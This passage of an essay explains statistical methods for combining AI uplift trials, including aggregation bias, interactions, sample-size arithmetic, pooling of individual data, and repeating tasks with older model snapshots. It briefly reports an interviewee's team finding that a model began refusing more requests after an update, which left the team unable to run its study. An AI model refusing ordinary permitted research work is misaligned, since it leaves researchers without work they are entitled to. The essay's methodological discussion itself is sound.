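The same thing happens with real data. *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* (Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed trials of a programme that sent stroke patients home from hospital early with support. The programme shortened hospital stays less in trials where more patients had a carer (p < 0.001). Within trials, it seemed to help patients with a carer more than those without, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.077).

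Combining evidence from within trials with evidence from differences between trials can also make a doubtful result look firm. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2020) used ten trials of blood-pressure drugs to examine whether the effect of treatment varied with age. In comparisons within trials, the effect changed by −0.036 units of blood pressure per year of age, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.12. A model that also used differences between trials gave −0.079, with an interval from −0.14 to −0.02. The second result is more precise and statistically significant, but much of it comes from comparing trials that differed in ways other than age.

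Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025), in *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*, describe aggregation bias as confounding between trials. They simulated five trials of 100,000 people each, so chance had almost no influence. Within each trial, the treatment helped people with and without antibodies equally. But it worked less well in the trials where more people had antibodies, so pooling everyone in one model made it falsely appear to help people without antibodies more.

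The simulations also showed that the share of participants who receive the treatment can bias the results. Suppose laboratory experience affects performance much more in some uplift trials than in others, with or without AI, and those trials also put more of their participants in the AI arm. A model that assumes experience has the same effect in every trial could then make it look as if experienced people gain more from AI when they don't.

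### What meta-regression is good for

People will compare trials even if nobody runs a regression. Someone who believes that laboratory work removes most of the benefit of AI can cite only Active Site's trial and Zhang and colleagues' trial. In a meta-regression, the analyst has to include every comparable trial, record its features and report how uncertain the answer is. An informal comparison is just as uncertain, but it doesn't include an estimate of that uncertainty. In the five-trial example, the meta-regression's interval was too wide to show even whether laboratory work lowers uplift.

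A regression can also provide evidence against an explanation. Suppose someone argues that safeguards are the main reason results differ, but a regression on 40 comparable trials finds a coefficient for safeguards close to zero, with a narrow interval. Safeguards could still matter, because another feature of the trials might be masking their effect. But anyone who still defended the claim would have to name that feature, and others could then check it.

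Meta-regression is easiest to defend when used for prediction, because prediction does not require knowing the cause. If laboratory trials remain long and written ones short, a regression could predict the result of the next laboratory trial without establishing whether the setting or the time limit matters.

The data are too limited for useful predictions. A prediction interval is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial should fall. For the five trials without the laboratory feature, the usual formula gives a 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio of about 0.2 to 36. Brini and Leung generally recommend such intervals only for ten or more studies. Predictions also become unreliable when a new trial's design differs from past ones, for example if it gives people the kind of agents that later solved all of RAND's cyber challenges.

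### Why there may be no single effect of skill or time

More trials, with more varied designs, would ease the shortage of data and the overlap between features. Interactions are a harder problem because one coefficient cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on other features.

Suppose that extending the time limit from a day to a week lowers the gain from AI by 15 percentage points on written tasks, because the control arm catches up, but raises it by 15 points on laboratory tasks, because AI lets people finish work they could not have done alone. Two analysts each collect trials with a balanced mixture of time limits and give every trial equal weight. If 80% of the first analyst's trials are written, the estimated effect of the extra time is −9 points. If 20% of the second analyst's trials are written, the estimate is +9 points. Both calculations are correct, but each coefficient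 describes the mixture of trials that the analyst happened to have.

The effect of skill probably also depends on the task, since novices may gain more on easy tasks and experts on hard ones. An analyst can add interaction terms to the regression, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. Seven features and their 21 pairs require 28 coefficients. At ten trials per coefficient, the analyst would need 280 trials, and the model would still leave out effects that depend on three features at once.

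### What hundreds of experiments can and cannot show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on ordinary uses of AI. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on average than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). With this many experiments, leaving out any one barely changed the average, whereas leaving out one trial in the five-trial example could reverse the sign of the laboratory coefficient.

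The larger dataset also showed patterns that a handful of trials could not. When people chose between fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did significantly better when people created something, such as text or an image, than when they made choices. AI also improved people's performance more when it was better at the task than they were. That fits the earlier formula for deference, in which the gain depends on the gap between the model's accuracy and the person's. Some of this pattern could be an artefact, though, because the gain and the gap both depend on how well people happened to do alone. Regressions on the control group's success rate have the same problem.

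Much of the variation remained unexplained, with an I² of 94% for the comparison with people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some features interacted, such as the type of AI and whether it explained its answers, but 106 experiments were too few to test this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The average benefit over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations, and I² was still 93%. This is expected because adding studies gives a more precise measure of the differences between experiments but does not remove them.

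Some conclusions about individual features changed. In 2024, neither explanations from the AI nor the type of participant had a significant effect, and the team suggested that researchers might give these topics less attention. In 2026, people gained more when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002), and workers recruited through online platforms gained less than other participants (p < 0.001). The larger sample may have revealed existing effects, newer AI may work differently, or the studies with explanations may have differed in some other way. The team tested each feature in a separate regression without correcting for the number of tests. It treats the results as descriptive and calls for controlled experiments.

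One experiment in the 2024 dataset kept the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI (73%) the same across several tasks. With AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at classifying birds. The interface and the AI's accuracy cannot explain the difference between those gains, although they could if separate teams had run the two tasks.

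### Randomising more than access to AI

The best evidence about a feature comes from assigning it at random within a trial. Safeguards and model versions are the easiest features to assign, because researchers only have to change the software. Anthropic did this with safeguards in its Claude 3 trial. Researchers could also assign time limits at random. Recording everyone's progress at several points in one long trial would be easier but less informative, because people who know they have eight weeks may work differently from people who have only one.

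The type of task is harder to vary, but a 2 × 2 trial could do it by randomly assigning each person to a written or laboratory task, with or without AI. The invented success rates below show one possible result.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Laboratory | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The average gain from AI is 20 points, and the difference between the two gains (the interaction) is also 20 points. The researchers should choose tasks that people complete at similar rates without AI, as here, so that the result does not depend on whether they compare differences or ratios. They would also have to allow the same number of weeks for both tasks, or the trial would measure the combined effect of the setting and the time limit.

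Although the interaction is as large as the average gain, detecting it takes about four times as many people. The average gain compares one half of the participants with the other half, while the interaction compares four groups that each contain a quarter of them. If N people divide equally into the four groups and the variance of the outcome is σ² in each, then:

Variance of the average gain = 4σ² / N

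Variance of the interaction = 16σ² / N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice as large, and halving it requires four times the sample. With the success rates in the table, a trial would need about 153 people, as many as took part in Active Site's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gain. It would need about 612 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction, or roughly 2,450 if the interaction were only 10 points.

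These figures use the standard 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new causal claims. That stricter level would raise the 612 to about 1,040. Riley and colleagues likewise put the requirement for a typical medical trial at four times the usual sample or more.

Having each person do both tasks would considerably reduce the number of people needed, because differences in ability between people would largely cancel out. If success at the two tasks had a correlation of 0.4, about 184 people would be enough to detect the 20-point interaction. Each person would have twice as much work, and the researchers would need to randomise the order of the tasks because experience with one could help with the other.

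Active Site's trial already allows this kind of comparison because the same people attempted several tasks. The odds ratio was 1.79 for cell culture and 0.82 for DNA assembly. Differences in participants or sponsor cannot explain the gap, but chance might. The p-value for the difference is about 0.07 if the correlation between the tasks is 0.4, and about 0.16 if there is no correlation.

### Pooling people instead of trial averages

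Researchers cannot randomly assign someone to be an expert. For participants' traits, the best available evidence comes from combining individual results from several trials while separating comparisons within trials from comparisons between them. One way to do this is to model each person's expected gain as:

Gain = φ + γ_A × (share of experts in the trial) + γ_W × (expert − share of experts in the trial)

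Here "expert" is 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice. The coefficient γ_A describes how gains differ across trials, and γ_W describes how they differ between people within a trial. In the invented example of experts and novices, φ is 40, γ_A is −40 and γ_W is +10. A model that left out the γ_A term and used "expert" without subtracting the trial's share of experts would blend γ_A and γ_W into one misleading estimate.

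A simpler method is to calculate the difference between experts' and novices' gains within each trial, then average those differences across trials. In the example, the difference is 10 points in every trial, so the average is also 10.

Fisher and colleagues point out that the two-stage method can also use published subgroup results. This would help uplift research, where security rules may prevent teams from sharing individual participants' records. A team could instead publish the gain and its standard error for each skill level. Researchers could then pool the estimated difference in gain between technical participants and novices in RAND's cyber trial with estimates from other trials.

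Few published trials could currently contribute much. A trial with only novices can't compare novices with experts, however large it is. In the stroke example, Fisher and colleagues had to leave out a large trial in Montreal because every patient had a carer.

Sorting people into novices and experts also wastes information. Riley and colleagues recommend keeping continuous traits on their original scale. They cite an analysis of pregnancy trials in which dividing women into two groups by body mass index lost as much information as discarding a third of the data. Analysts should also allow for curved relationships. In the blood-pressure trials, a straight line showed no clear relationship with age, but a curve suggested that treatment lowered blood pressure by about 3 mmHg more at 55 than at 40. If people with moderate training gain most from AI, a straight line fitted across all skill levels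 could hide this.

Even when a difference between groups within trials is well estimated, the trait that separates the groups may not be its cause. *Use of multiple covariates in assessing treatment-effect modifiers* gives the example of a cancer drug that works only once the disease has spread. If older patients more often have advanced disease, the drug will seem to work better because of age. Similarly, if experts gain more in an uplift trial, the reason could be that they have more practice with AI. Participant-level data can show which participants gain more, but analysts have to examine related traits together to learn why.

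### Running the same tasks again

A weaker but still useful approach is to repeat the same task with each new generation of models, so that differences between tasks can't explain changes in uplift. Each repeat needs a new control arm, because search engines and people's habits also change. But a new control arm does not show whether people have become better at using AI.

Keeping an older model available would solve this. In the invented example below, researchers run the same task in two different years and include the older model both times.

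| Year | Without AI | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | Not available |
| Second | 15% | 28% | 40% |

The gain from the best available model rises from 10 percentage points to 25. The old model's gain rises from 10 to 13, so 3 of the additional 15 points come from changes in the participants or their surroundings, and the other 12 come from the new model. The researchers assign both models at random in the second year, so the 12-point difference between them is as sound as any comparison within a trial.

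Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed two kinds of shared infrastructure that would make such repeats possible. The first is a library of standard tasks, which a consortium could develop so that no single team bears the full cost. Before a trial, subject experts and officials would judge how well each task represents the real activity, and researchers would record what different results would imply. The second is access to fixed versions of models, or snapshots, for as long as a study lasts. One interviewee's team found that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version.

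Both proposals depend on cooperation from developers. A company may not want to keep an old model running, especially without safeguards. Paskov and colleagues note that snapshots need not be public, since researchers could use them in a secure environment. Tasks raise a similar difficulty. Vaccaro and colleagues wanted an open repository of raw data and interaction logs for research on people working with AI, but publishing the logs of a biological uplift trial could help an attacker. Interviewees suggested giving different readers different levels of detail and having advisory boards of scientists and security specialists judge what is safe to release.

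Money and time also limit how often uplift trials can be repeated. A team can run a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people and paying them for their time. Yearly repeats look feasible for written and cyber tasks that take a day or two. An eight-week laboratory trial with three arms would be much harder to repeat, so evidence about laboratory work will probably continue to lag furthest behind the models.
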